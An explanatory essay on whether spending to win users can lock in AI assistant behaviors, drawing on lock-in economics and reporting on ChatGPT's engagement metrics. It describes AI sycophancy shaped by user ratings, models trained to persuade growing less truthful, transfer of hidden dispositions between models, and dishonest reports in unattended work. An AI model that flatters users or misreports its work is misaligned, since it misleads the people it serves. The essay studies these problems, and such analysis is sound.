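# User acquisition spending and which AI behaviors become locked in

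## What does it mean for spending on users to lock in an AI behavior?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Most people who use one pay nothing for it. Anthropic has the highest share of paying users in the field, at only 13%, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026). The companies cover the cost of everyone else because they expect those users to bring in money later.

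To keep the users it has paid for, a company can change how its assistant behaves, for example by making it warmer or quicker to agree. If rivals do the same, people could come to expect that behavior from any assistant, and it could persist after companies stop spending to attract users.

### The basic terms

User acquisition spending is everything a company gives up to gain users. For a gym, that includes both the leaflets it hands out and the first month it gives away. For an app, it includes advertising (TikTok bought a lot of it on rival social networks), free service, cash giveaways, discounts and payments to other companies for a prominent place on their devices or websites. A company's marketing bill may not include all of this. OpenAI's was almost $6 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). When the research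 group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's costs, it counted advertisements, promotions and discounts as sales and marketing, but listed the computing that serves free users separately.

A company subsidizes a product when it supplies it below cost, or pays people to use it, in the hope of later profit. The economist Paul Klemperer uses the familiar example of a cheap printer with expensive ink. His *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) is a short survey of why such offers can be profitable. A default is the product or setting a person gets without making a choice, like the ringtone on a new phone.

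Network effects and switching costs can keep people with a product after a subsidy or a default has led them to it. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is more useful when there are more people to call. A switching cost is the money, time, data or habit a user loses by moving to a rival. Changing banks takes an afternoon of paperwork, and a traveler who switches airlines before earning a free flight loses the miles. Klemperer's general rule is that a switching cost exists whenever a customer has invested in one seller and would have to repeat the investment with another.

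A design norm is a way of building a product that most rivals share and most users expect, such as the order of the letters on an English keyboard.

A product or norm is locked in when it persists because leaving it is difficult or expensive, even if an alternative would serve people better. For example, a household may stay with a bank it dislikes because all its salaries and bills go through the account. Such customers are slow to move even when there is a better supplier, and Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* points out that this gives the seller power over them. Persistence alone doesn't prove lock-in, since people also stay with things because they like them, and much of the argument over AI assistants is about which of these is happening. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean that a whole population becomes confident of false beliefs because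 people and language models keep reinforcing each other's opinions. The concern about spending is with how products behave rather than what people believe.

### From spending to a standard behavior

Four things have to happen before spending on users can lock in a behavior.

1. Spending brings users.
2. The users stay.
3. The company shapes its assistant's behavior to win and keep them.
4. Rivals copy the behavior until people expect it.

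The chain is only as good as its weakest link. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Every step of this argument is open to doubt. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes ChatGPT as starting in late 2022 as a "slapdash demonstration". It drew the world's attention without a comparably large marketing campaign, though the company was still giving something up by offering it for free. And people who come for a free offer may leave when it ends, as many gym members do.

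The best direct evidence that companies adjust AI behavior to keep users comes from inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, found that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that in December 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, of whom OpenAI then had 1.2 billion. It is not obvious how this shift will affect the assistant's behavior, because OpenAI's advertising business and its sales to businesses are both growing fast. Advertising generally rewards attention, but an employer has little reason to pay for an assistant that keeps staff chatting.

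One company's choice of AI behavior becomes every company's when rivals copy it. A rival doesn't have to subsidize users to do this. It only needs to believe that users now expect the behavior and will go elsewhere if they don't find it.

### Three things that can lock in

People who worry about lock-in are often thinking of a company's lead, which can shrink. Sensor Tower figures reported by Nolan show that ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, its first time below half, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at about 10.3%. If the lead were all that mattered, this would be fairly strong evidence that early spending had not locked it in.

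A design norm is different, and it can outlive the company that started it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in a much-debated paper, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington, a gun maker, took over manufacture in 1873 and nearly went bankrupt. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other makers soon had designs with no arms to jam, and some used a more sensible layout, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

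They did so because typists had learned Remington's layout when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s. A manufacturer could rearrange its keys at little cost, but a trained typist would have found it hard to relearn them. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that employers had, so each choice of that layout made the next more likely. By then, typists' habits and rival firms' products sustained the layout, so it hardly depended on how well Remington did.

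The same could happen with assistants. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini will still expect what they got used to in ChatGPT, so a norm could spread even while the company that started it loses market share. However, talking to an assistant takes little training, and it isn't clear that users form habits as hard to change as a typist's. A company can also offer several personalities at once, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it let customers pick a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" one. But users may not take advantage of the choice. The Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to the rival Dvorak layout, and David suspected that few people would ever use it.

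A disposition is a tendency that training has put into the model itself, the system that produces an assistant's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' tastes shape these dispositions. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, the model becomes more agreeable without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

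An AI behavior can persist because the model version that has it also has improvements the company wants to keep. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, it went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did so because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

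Dispositions may also pass from one model to the next, since developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model, trained on those paraphrases, came to prefer the same animal by up to 19 percentage points more than before, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Inspecting the text would not have revealed the preference. Researchers dispute how widely this effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that takes little compute because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A fondness for an animal is also quite different from a habit of flattery in a commercial product. Companies can reduce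 a disposition through training if they choose to. GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default model in August 2025, was less validating than the model it replaced.

### Engagement, restraint and two senses of safety

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or days on which users return. The maker of an engagement-maximizing assistant tunes its behavior mainly to raise those measures. The maker of a safety-conscious assistant accepts some loss of use or revenue to reduce harm to users or others. Real companies fall between these two extremes, and their positions shift over time.

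OpenAI, for example, wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it didn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but in the same passage said it tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI argued that returning can be a sign of usefulness, but people also return to things that are bad for them. Days after publishing this, the company released GPT-5, which was less validating. By October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users (different people using the product on a given day) by 5% by the end of the year.

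Anthropic puts itself nearer the other end. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised to keep advertisements out of Claude because they would create an incentive to maximize time spent and return visits, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Anthropic also advertises its own products and offers a free version, so a company can spend to win users and still restrain its AI's behavior.

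The word "safety" covers both behaviors that users can notice and behaviors they rarely see, and competition affects the two very differently. Users can reward or punish a company for behaviors they notice, such as flattery, making them dependent on the assistant, or how it handles a person in crisis. But almost nobody sees the safeguards that stop a criminal from getting help with an attack, except people attempting one. Users also rarely see dishonesty in unattended work, where an assistant works alone for hours and then reports what it did. They have to rely on the company, or on someone who checks it, for the behaviors they don't see.

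A company can guard against malicious users while neglecting how its model treats ordinary ones. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release in spring 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test before release tracked sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Users notice only some of the AI behaviors that are visible to them. The users whose posts appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) noticed flattery. Many believed it was a deliberate business decision, and some stopped using AI for emotional matters. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that differences in sycophancy on standard tests did not necessarily match what people perceived when they used the assistants, and that users may not approve of the assistant that holds to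 a correct answer under pressure. Few users see how an assistant handles a crisis, and the public mostly learns of failures from journalists and courts. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025.

### Money, quality or rules

One view is that money determines which assistant behaviors become fixed. Early users matter more than late ones because later users follow them, so firms compete for them with introductory offers and price wars. Klemperer adds that the outcome tends to favor a technology with a single owner who can afford to promote it. On this view, the behaviors that spread are those of the companies that could pay for the most users, and competition for those users makes the behaviors worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, offer some support for the claim that competition makes behavior worse. They trained language models to win over customers, voters and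 social media audiences, and the models became less truthful even when explicitly told to stay truthful. However, those models were writing to persuade an audience on someone else's behalf, which differs somewhat from an assistant's job.

The rival view is that people leave a product that serves them badly, whatever it cost to recruit them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the details of the QWERTY story and doubt that network effects matter much in general, though Klemperer thinks the second doubt is probably a minority view. Newer evidence on assistants comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made a series of decisions, some with a chatbot's advice and some without. They found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was prompted to flatter more, and they were, if anything, less willing to use that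 version again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. They caution that this doesn't show people dislike flattery, since existing models may already supply about as much as people want. The experiment also covered only ten decisions, so it can't show the effects of months of daily use.

Or perhaps the law decides, along with gatekeepers, the companies that stand between an assistant and its users, such as phone makers or employers. In June 2026 the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. The bank JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff could use because of Anthropic's licensing terms. How many users Anthropic had won and how much they liked the product didn't matter in either case. But both cases concern access, and a rule about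 how an assistant should talk is harder to write. Klemperer cautiously favors compatibility between rival products, which makes switching easier, and recommends stronger protection against deception when buyers make their early choices. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that AI companies separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how to train and test the assistant, and that independent reviewers check the training against users' interests.

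## When can a subsidy fix a standard for good?

Every subsidy eventually ends, and much of its effect can end with it. The effect lasts only if the people who came for the money change what later, unsubsidized people choose. The economist Brian Arthur worked out when this happens in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), using a simple model of two technologies competing for the same users.

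### Arthur's model

An early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. If one side happens to get well ahead, the remaining drivers join it, because driving against traffic is dangerous. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the winning side need not be the better one. Once one side has won, a small payment to individual drivers would not get them to switch.

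The model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. A technology's value to a user has a fixed part, which reflects the user's taste, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already chosen it. Arthur was thinking mostly of technologies that improve with use, as supersonic aircraft did once their designs had been flown, but the arithmetic is the same for a network effect.

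While neither technology is far ahead, type R users pick A and type S users pick B. A's lead therefore goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Sooner or later, by chance, one technology gets so far ahead that even users who prefer the other one pick it. From then on everyone picks the leader, so its lead can only grow.

### What a temporary subsidy does

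Suppose that to a type R user, A is worth 10 + 0.1 × (users of A) and B is worth 8 + 0.1 × (users of B). For a type S user, the 10 and the 8 change places. A type S user will pick A when

8 + 0.1 × (users of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (users of B),

which is to say when A leads by more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 users. Type R users already pick A, so past that point everyone does. B takes the market in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. If both start from nothing, each has an even chance, and on average about 440 people have to choose before one of them breaks away. (This assumes that a user who finds the two equally valuable follows their own taste.)

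Now suppose A's maker pays 1.5 to everyone who picks A. To a type S user, A is worth 9.5 plus its network value, so A needs a lead of only 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 to start winning every user. B would now need a lead of more than 35 to attract type R users. If the payments never stop, A's chance of taking the market rises from 50% to about 86%.

But the payments lower the threshold only while they last. If A's maker stops paying when A is 12 ahead, the threshold goes back to 20, type S users go back to picking B, and each arrival is again equally likely to raise or lower A's lead. A then has about a 79% chance of eventually winning, but it isn't locked in. If the maker keeps paying until A is more than 20 ahead, it can stop without losing the lock-in, because every newcomer will then pick A without being paid. Once A's lead reaches 6, every arrival adds to it while the payments last, so the maker has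 to pay for only 15 more users.

In general, the lead A needs is the gap in taste minus the subsidy, all divided by the strength of the network effect. If the network effect is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the lead needed rises to 200 users without the subsidy and 50 with it. A's maker would have to keep subsidizing for another 150 users after everyone had started picking A. Without a subsidy, the race would take around 40,000 users to settle.

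Without a network effect, A's lead makes no difference to anyone. A type S user gets 9.5 from the subsidized A and 10 from B, so a subsidy of 1.5 wins none of them. A subsidy of 3 would win all of them, but type S users who arrived after it ended would pick B. Those who had taken the subsidy would still have A, but they would be a shrinking share of the market, which would drift back toward an even split.

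| Value added by each existing user | Lead A needs without a subsidy | Lead A needs with a subsidy of 1.5 | What happens when the subsidy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 20 | More than 5 | A keeps winning everyone only if it leads by more than 20 |
| 0.01 | More than 200 | More than 50 | A keeps winning everyone only if it leads by more than 200 |
| 0 | No lead is enough | No lead is enough | Newcomers choose by taste alone |

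A subsidy can also come too late. With a network effect of 0.1 and B already 100 users ahead, a payment of 1.5 achieves nothing. A's maker would have to offer more than 8 to win back even the people who prefer A, and more than 12 to win everyone. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favorite to support it at the outset. He warned that a small subsidy to a technology that has fallen behind will not help it catch up, while a large one may drive out the leader.

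Some of the model's results depend on assumptions that are implausible in real markets. The threshold is a fixed number of users, so a lead of 21 is decisive among a hundred people or a million, but only because each extra user adds as much value as the one before. Arthur notes that if these gains level off, both technologies can survive. He also assumes that people choose once and never reconsider, which describes a factory buying machinery better than someone with two free apps on a phone. Real people's tastes also vary much more than the model's two types allow. Arthur thought this would blur the threshold without removing the mechanism, since more and more people would give up their favorite as the other technology pulled ahead.

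The model gives a reason to ask how strong the network effect is before asking how much anyone spent. For AI assistants, that strength is disputed.

### When the technology has an owner

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut their price to attract adopters, and the 1.5 in the example has to come from outside the model. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) added an owner, which they called a sponsor. A sponsor has property rights in a technology and therefore a reason to invest in promoting it. In their model, an early group of buyers chooses before a later group, and both care about how many people end up with the same technology.

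A sponsor can sell below cost to the early group and recover the loss from the later one. Suppose the sponsor loses 5 on each of ten early buyers, and their presence makes its product worth 8 more than the rival to each of ten later buyers. It can then charge the later buyers nearly 8 above cost and come out almost 30 ahead. If anyone may make and sell the rival technology, none of its sellers will take an early loss, because competitors would share the later gain.

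Katz and Shapiro's results depend on which technologies have a sponsor. When neither has one, the technology that is better today has the advantage, because early buyers choose it and later buyers have a reason to follow. When only one has a sponsor, it may win even if it is inferior. This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that spending decides which technology wins. But when both have sponsors, the advantage goes to the technology that people expect to be better later. Its sponsor expects to earn more from later buyers, so it can afford a deeper discount at the start.

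*An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) put people in the roles of buyers and sellers to test the case with a single sponsor. The buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evidence for the theory as a whole was mixed.

The contest between assistant companies looks most like the case with two sponsors, since the leading companies can all afford to lose money on users for years. If so, their spending partly cancels out, and the company with the best prospects should do well. But nobody owns a design norm the way OpenAI owns ChatGPT. A rival can copy a friendly tone, or the habit of ending an answer with a question, for free. A more restrained way of answering has no owner either, so no company can subsidize it and then collect from everyone who adopts it later. Norms may therefore spread more like the technologies in Arthur's model, even while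 the companies that use them compete like Katz and Shapiro's sponsors.

### Bargain first, higher price later

Network effects influence people who have yet to choose a standard, while switching costs discourage existing users from leaving. In their 2007 survey of both subjects, Farrell and Klemperer describe the usual pattern as "bargains followed by ripoffs".

Suppose it costs a company 5 a year to serve a customer, and switching to a rival would cost the customer 3. In the second year the company can charge up to 8, because a rival selling at 5 would save the customer no more than the cost of switching. Companies compete for that extra 3 in the first year, which pushes the opening price down to 2. The customer pays 2 and then 8, the same total of 10 they would have paid with no switching cost.

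A generous opening offer therefore doesn't prove that customers will lose overall. *Coordination and Lock-In* argues that competition to sign up customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. The arithmetic works out so neatly only because customers expect the higher price and pay it in money. Someone who joins a free service may not foresee what they will give up later, and a company that can't raise its price may earn its return another way, such as by showing more ads.

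Switching costs also tend to keep companies from pursuing one another's customers, since a rival in the example has to undercut by more than 3 to win one over. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that the same costs can help small newcomers, because a company with many captive customers may prefer to keep charging them 8 and leave first-time customers to someone else.

A switching cost alone can't fix a standard for good. It keeps the people a subsidy brought in, perhaps for years, but new users have nothing to lose by choosing something else. To last, a standard has to keep attracting new users, so its existing users must give newcomers a reason to choose it.

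### What people expect others to do

People may also join a service because they expect everyone else to. Arthur left this out of his main model, but thought that expectations "founded on very little" could be self-fulfilling and make lock-in worse. *Dynamic competition with network externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2020) models such expectations by making the platform that won the last round "focal" in the next, which means that people join it whenever joining makes sense if everyone else joins too.

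This gives the previous winner a large advantage. Say an old platform is worth 4 to a user on its own, a new one is worth 5, and either is worth another 6 if everyone else uses it. Users would be better off if they all moved, since each would get 11 instead of 10. But someone who expects the others to stay compares 10 with 5, so the new platform's owner would have to pay each user more than 5 to switch. The owner might be willing to do so, because winning this round would lead people to expect the new platform to win the next.

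Whether the better platform wins depends on how long the competition lasts and how far ahead the platforms' owners look. If the competition has a known last round and the owners are patient, the better platform wins. With no last round, Halaburda and colleagues found that either platform can dominate indefinitely, including the worse one. This is because being the expected winner is worth most to a platform that will keep that position, and without a last round, either platform could be the one that keeps it.

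In their last case, quality goes up and down at random, which is closer to the market for assistants, where the best model often changes from one release to the next. The platform that is better on average is more likely to win, even in a round when it is worse, and this tendency grows stronger as the platforms become more patient. Patient owners can therefore leave users worse off, because a company that is usually the best will pay to keep its place while its product is temporarily worse. So investors who tolerate long losses don't necessarily help the best current product win.

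Advertising can work by changing people's expectations, an effect that Arthur's model does not include. A campaign that persuades people that everyone will soon be using a product may bring in users without making the product better or cheaper. It can also fail suddenly if people stop believing it.

### The argument over QWERTY

This shows that lock-in to a worse standard is possible. Economists have argued for decades about whether it actually happens, mostly about the typewriter keyboard. David traced QWERTY's survival to typists' training and concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

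Calling a keyboard layout "wrong" implies that a better one exists, and David's candidate was the layout August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s. In 1983, Arthur repeated a report that it was 35% faster. David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on it would recover the cost within ten days of starting. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the evidence and found much smaller differences. Three ergonomic studies they cited put the advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. They later described the evidence for the usual story as "cooked" in *Typing Errors* (1996), which presented their argument to a wider audience in *Reason*.

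Whether retraining is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the gain. For someone who types two hours a day, a 5% gain saves about six minutes a day. If retraining took 100 hours, they would need roughly 1,000 working days, or about four years, to recover the time. Many people would reasonably not bother, in which case QWERTY's survival is weak evidence about whether markets make mistakes. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, defends QWERTY more strongly, arguing that the layout and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient answers to the needs and technical problems of their own settings.

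In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis turned their objection into a general test. Path dependence means that where people end up depends on where they started. They divided it into three degrees, which they illustrated with VHS and Beta, two incompatible home video formats.

- **First degree:** the formats were equally good and chance picked VHS. The choice lasted, but nobody lost by it. The worked example above is like this, since A and B are equally good overall.
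- **Second degree:** Beta later turned out to be better, but nobody could have known when people were choosing. They may regret the result, but nobody made an avoidable mistake.
- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better and that a workable way of getting it existed, and the market still settled on VHS. It would also count if everyone today would gain from switching, after paying the costs, and they still didn't switch.

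Only the third degree shows that a market has failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis say that nobody has convincingly documented a case of it. They think writers on the subject often prove one of the weaker claims, which is easy, and let readers believe they have proved the strongest.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that the third degree is likely in theory. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives its first user only 4, though B improves faster and eventually overtakes A. Everyone picks A, so B never gets started. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if users know the payoffs and expect enough others to join them, they can all pick B. If nobody knows the payoffs, nobody made an avoidable mistake. And if only a few people know, they can buy the rights to B, pay the first users to join and profit from the later ones. They calculate that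 if the technologies were towns competing for 100 firms, a landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them, and a landowner in town B several hundred more, because B creates more wealth.

On this argument, spending on users lets the better product recover from a bad start. The history of VHS gives some support to this view, which is a serious challenge to the idea that subsidies lock in bad products. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 and was outselling it within months. The two sides roughly matched each other's prices. When the VHS machine sold for $1,000, a Beta seller cut its price to $996. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS won because its larger cassette could record for longer. By 1984, every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

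The argument is weakest in assuming that an owner can collect what the better product is worth. A landowner can charge more rent in a thriving town, but an assistant that talks someone out of a ruinous decision may greatly help a family who never pay for it. And if customers will pay for something that harms them, the owner of the harmful product can have the larger budget. "Better" in this argument means more profitable to an owner who can look ahead, which isn't always what users would choose on reflection.

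Liebowitz and Margolis also set a demanding standard of proof, which requires a workable remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of running it. If organizing a switch is too expensive, they conclude that the switch wasn't worth making. This is a sensible rule for a government deciding whether to intervene, but it excludes the strongest forms of lock-in, where organizing an exit is too expensive for anyone, from counting as failures. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the policy implications of his work were subtler than his critics presumed and usually quite different. Lewin, reviewing the dispute, describes the worry as being stuck with an outcome worse than one that "is, or was, available". A better option that was available in 1880 may not be worth switching to now, so it matters whether someone is claiming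 that a better option is available or only that one was.

### What a claim of lock-in has to show

Someone who says that spending on users locked in a product or a behavior needs evidence for each of these:

1. **The spending changed the outcome.** Without it, another product or behavior would probably have won, or the race would still be open.
2. **Early users affected later choices.** This could happen through a network effect, through expectations, or because rivals copied what the early users had come to expect. Switching costs explain only why the early users themselves stayed.
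3. **The result outlasted the money.** While companies are still paying for users, nobody can tell whether those users would stay or whether new ones would come.
4. **Leaving is costly.** Otherwise the product may simply be popular.
5. **The thing that persisted is the thing in question.** Evidence that a company's lead has lasted is not evidence about a behavior.
6. **A better alternative was available.** People knew of it or could have found out about it, and it was worth having after the cost of switching.

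The sixth condition is the hardest to meet, and people will disagree about how strictly to apply it. If the better alternative became known only later, the product may still be locked in, but it is unfair to say that anyone chose badly at the time.

QWERTY, the most famous candidate, fails the first condition, since David credits its success to touch typing and not to anything Remington spent on winning users. Arthur gives an even clearer example of a standard that became fixed without a subsidy. The fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral has hands that turn anticlockwise, but clockmakers stopped building clocks that way after about 1550, and as far as anyone knows, nobody paid them to stop.

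## Which behaviors does paid growth favor?

How much a company earns from each user it pays to acquire depends partly on how its assistant behaves. Companies that earn more per user can afford to acquire more users, so after a few years most people could be using assistants with the more profitable behaviors, even if nobody intended this.

### What a new user is worth

The most a company can pay for a new user without losing money is that user's lifetime value, the total profit it expects before the user leaves. The simplest formula is

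lifetime value = monthly profit per user ÷ share of users who leave each month.

Dividing by the share who leave gives the right answer because that share determines how long people stay. If 10% leave every month, the average user stays for 10 months.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant that is engaging and ad-funded earns $1.20 per user per month and loses 10% of its users each month, so each user is worth 1.20 ÷ 0.10 = $12. A more restrained assistant earns $1.00 per user per month and loses 15%, so each user is worth 1.00 ÷ 0.15 = $6.67.

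Suppose both companies advertise on a social network that auctions its ad space. The engaging assistant's maker can bid up to $12 for each new user, while the restrained assistant's maker can bid only up to $6.67. If a new user costs $6, the engaging assistant's maker earns $6 on each one and its rival earns 67 cents. Each of its users is worth less than twice as much as one of its rival's, but leaves nine times as much money for buying more users. If the price rises above $6.67, the restrained assistant's maker can't profitably buy any.

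Most of the gap comes from retention. If the restrained assistant earned $1.20 but still kept only 85% of its users, each user would be worth $8. If it instead earned $1.00 and kept 90%, each user would be worth $10. This may be why the ChatGPT team focused so much on how many people came back.

A restrained assistant can catch up if enough people pay for it. Suppose 13% of its users subscribe, as with Claude, and each subscriber yields a profit of $10 a month while other users yield nothing. The assistant then earns $1.30 per user and has to keep about 89% of its users each month to match the $12. But few assistants get so many people to pay. For October 2025, *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers, or about 4%. At that rate, the restrained assistant would earn 44 cents per user and would have to keep more than 96% of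 its users each month.

The formula doesn't account for new users usually leaving faster than old ones, or for satisfied users bringing in friends for free, which is worth more to a company whose product people recommend. Companies also bid more for some people than for others. The restrained assistant's maker might outbid its rival for accountants and programmers, who are likely to subscribe, and lose the bidding for people with plenty of free time but little money. Different groups would then use different kinds of assistant, instead of one kind becoming standard for everyone.

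### The customer who might not buy

A company gives some customers more weight than others when it designs its product. In the economist Michael Spence's analysis, *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), a monopolist sets quality to suit the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. If it raised the price by more than an improvement is worth to that customer, it would lose the sale, so the price doesn't reflect what the improvement is worth to everyone else.

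Suppose 60 regular customers would pay up to $30 for a product, and 40 occasional customers would pay up to $20. The company charges everyone $20 and earns $2,000. An improvement would cost $2 per customer and be worth $5 to each regular customer and $1 to each occasional one, for a total benefit of $340 at a cost of $200. But to keep the occasional customers, the company could raise its price only to $21, so it would spend $200 to gain $100. Charging $35 and serving only the regular customers would also leave it slightly worse off, so it doesn't make the improvement.

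The company may even make the product worse for most customers. Suppose a change that costs nothing makes the product worth $3 more to each occasional customer and $4 less to each regular one. The company can then charge everyone $23 and collect an extra $300, even though the product is worth $120 less to its customers in total.

Spence's argument doesn't show that assistants will get worse, because the effect on quality depends on who the marginal customers are. If they care more about quality than the average customer does, a company will supply more of it than is worthwhile.

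Ivan Vendrov's essay "The Tyranny of the Marginal User" (2023) argues that free apps such as the dating site OkCupid got worse as the companies behind them grew because those companies judge their work by daily active users. That count rises when a change attracts someone who barely cares about the app, but not when it delights someone who already opens it every day. After years of changes made to raise the count, the app suits a person with almost no patience and no interest in learning how it works.

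*eternalizing septembers*, a note from 2025, turns this into a mathematical model and applies it to chatbots. (The title refers to 1993, when a constant flow of newcomers from AOL overwhelmed the customs of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.) In the model, a user gets some value from having the product at all and some from each hour of use. The company can make each hour more appealing to a mass audience, but doing so reduces the product's value to the people who liked it as it was. A company that sells only subscriptions makes this trade as long as it gains more subscribers than it loses. If the company also sells ads, it earns money from every additional hour of use, so it changes the design even more. The note suggests that for a chatbot, this would mean longer and more flattering answers.

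The result assumes that the people who value the product most use it least. That may be true of a hobbyists' forum, but it seems doubtful for assistants, because programmers are among the most demanding users and can also be among the heaviest. If demanding users are also heavy users, a company that wants more hours of use has good reason to please them.

### More use and less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company can make its users worse off even if it only wants to make them happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

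In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, there is a probability *p* that impulse carries them straight on to the next, whether or not they would choose it on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality of the content "moreishness". There is also a probability *q* that the person's more considered self still wants to continue. Each item it wants is worth *v*, and the time any item takes would have been worth *W* if spent on something else. On average,

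items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*).

In both lines, the part before *p* appears covers the items the person wants. The rest covers the items they view after they have had enough but before they manage to stop.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The person wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. If the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, this is what happens:

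| Chance that impulse carries the person on (*p*) | Average items viewed | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0, because the person quits |

Engagement doubles while the benefit disappears. The person then realizes a visit is no longer worth it and stops coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

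Suppose the company instead makes its content interesting for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.9 and *p* stays at 0. The person again views 10 items on average, but the benefit is 10 instead of 0. If the company gives the two versions to random groups of users (an A/B test) and compares only average session lengths, the versions look equally good.

If each item also becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, engagement and benefit rise together at first. With the numbers above, and *v* rising by 1 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the benefit peaks at about 6.5, in a session of about six items. The person still gets no benefit from the longest session, which is 14 or 15 items.

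This theory is about feeds, and an assistant differs from a feed because the user has to type something before the next answer appears. An offer to do one more thing might have a similar pull, but a person who came to fix a spreadsheet has a natural place to stop. In the model, the considered self decides whether to come back, which suggests that return visits are a better measure than time spent. They are still a crude measure, because everyone in the first three rows of the table keeps returning, including the person whose benefit has fallen from 5 to 2.

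### Every reply costs money

None of these models includes the cost of serving a user for longer. That omission is reasonable for a social network, where showing one more post costs almost nothing. But an assistant has to compute every reply, and that expense is the main objection to the idea that its maker wants people to keep talking.

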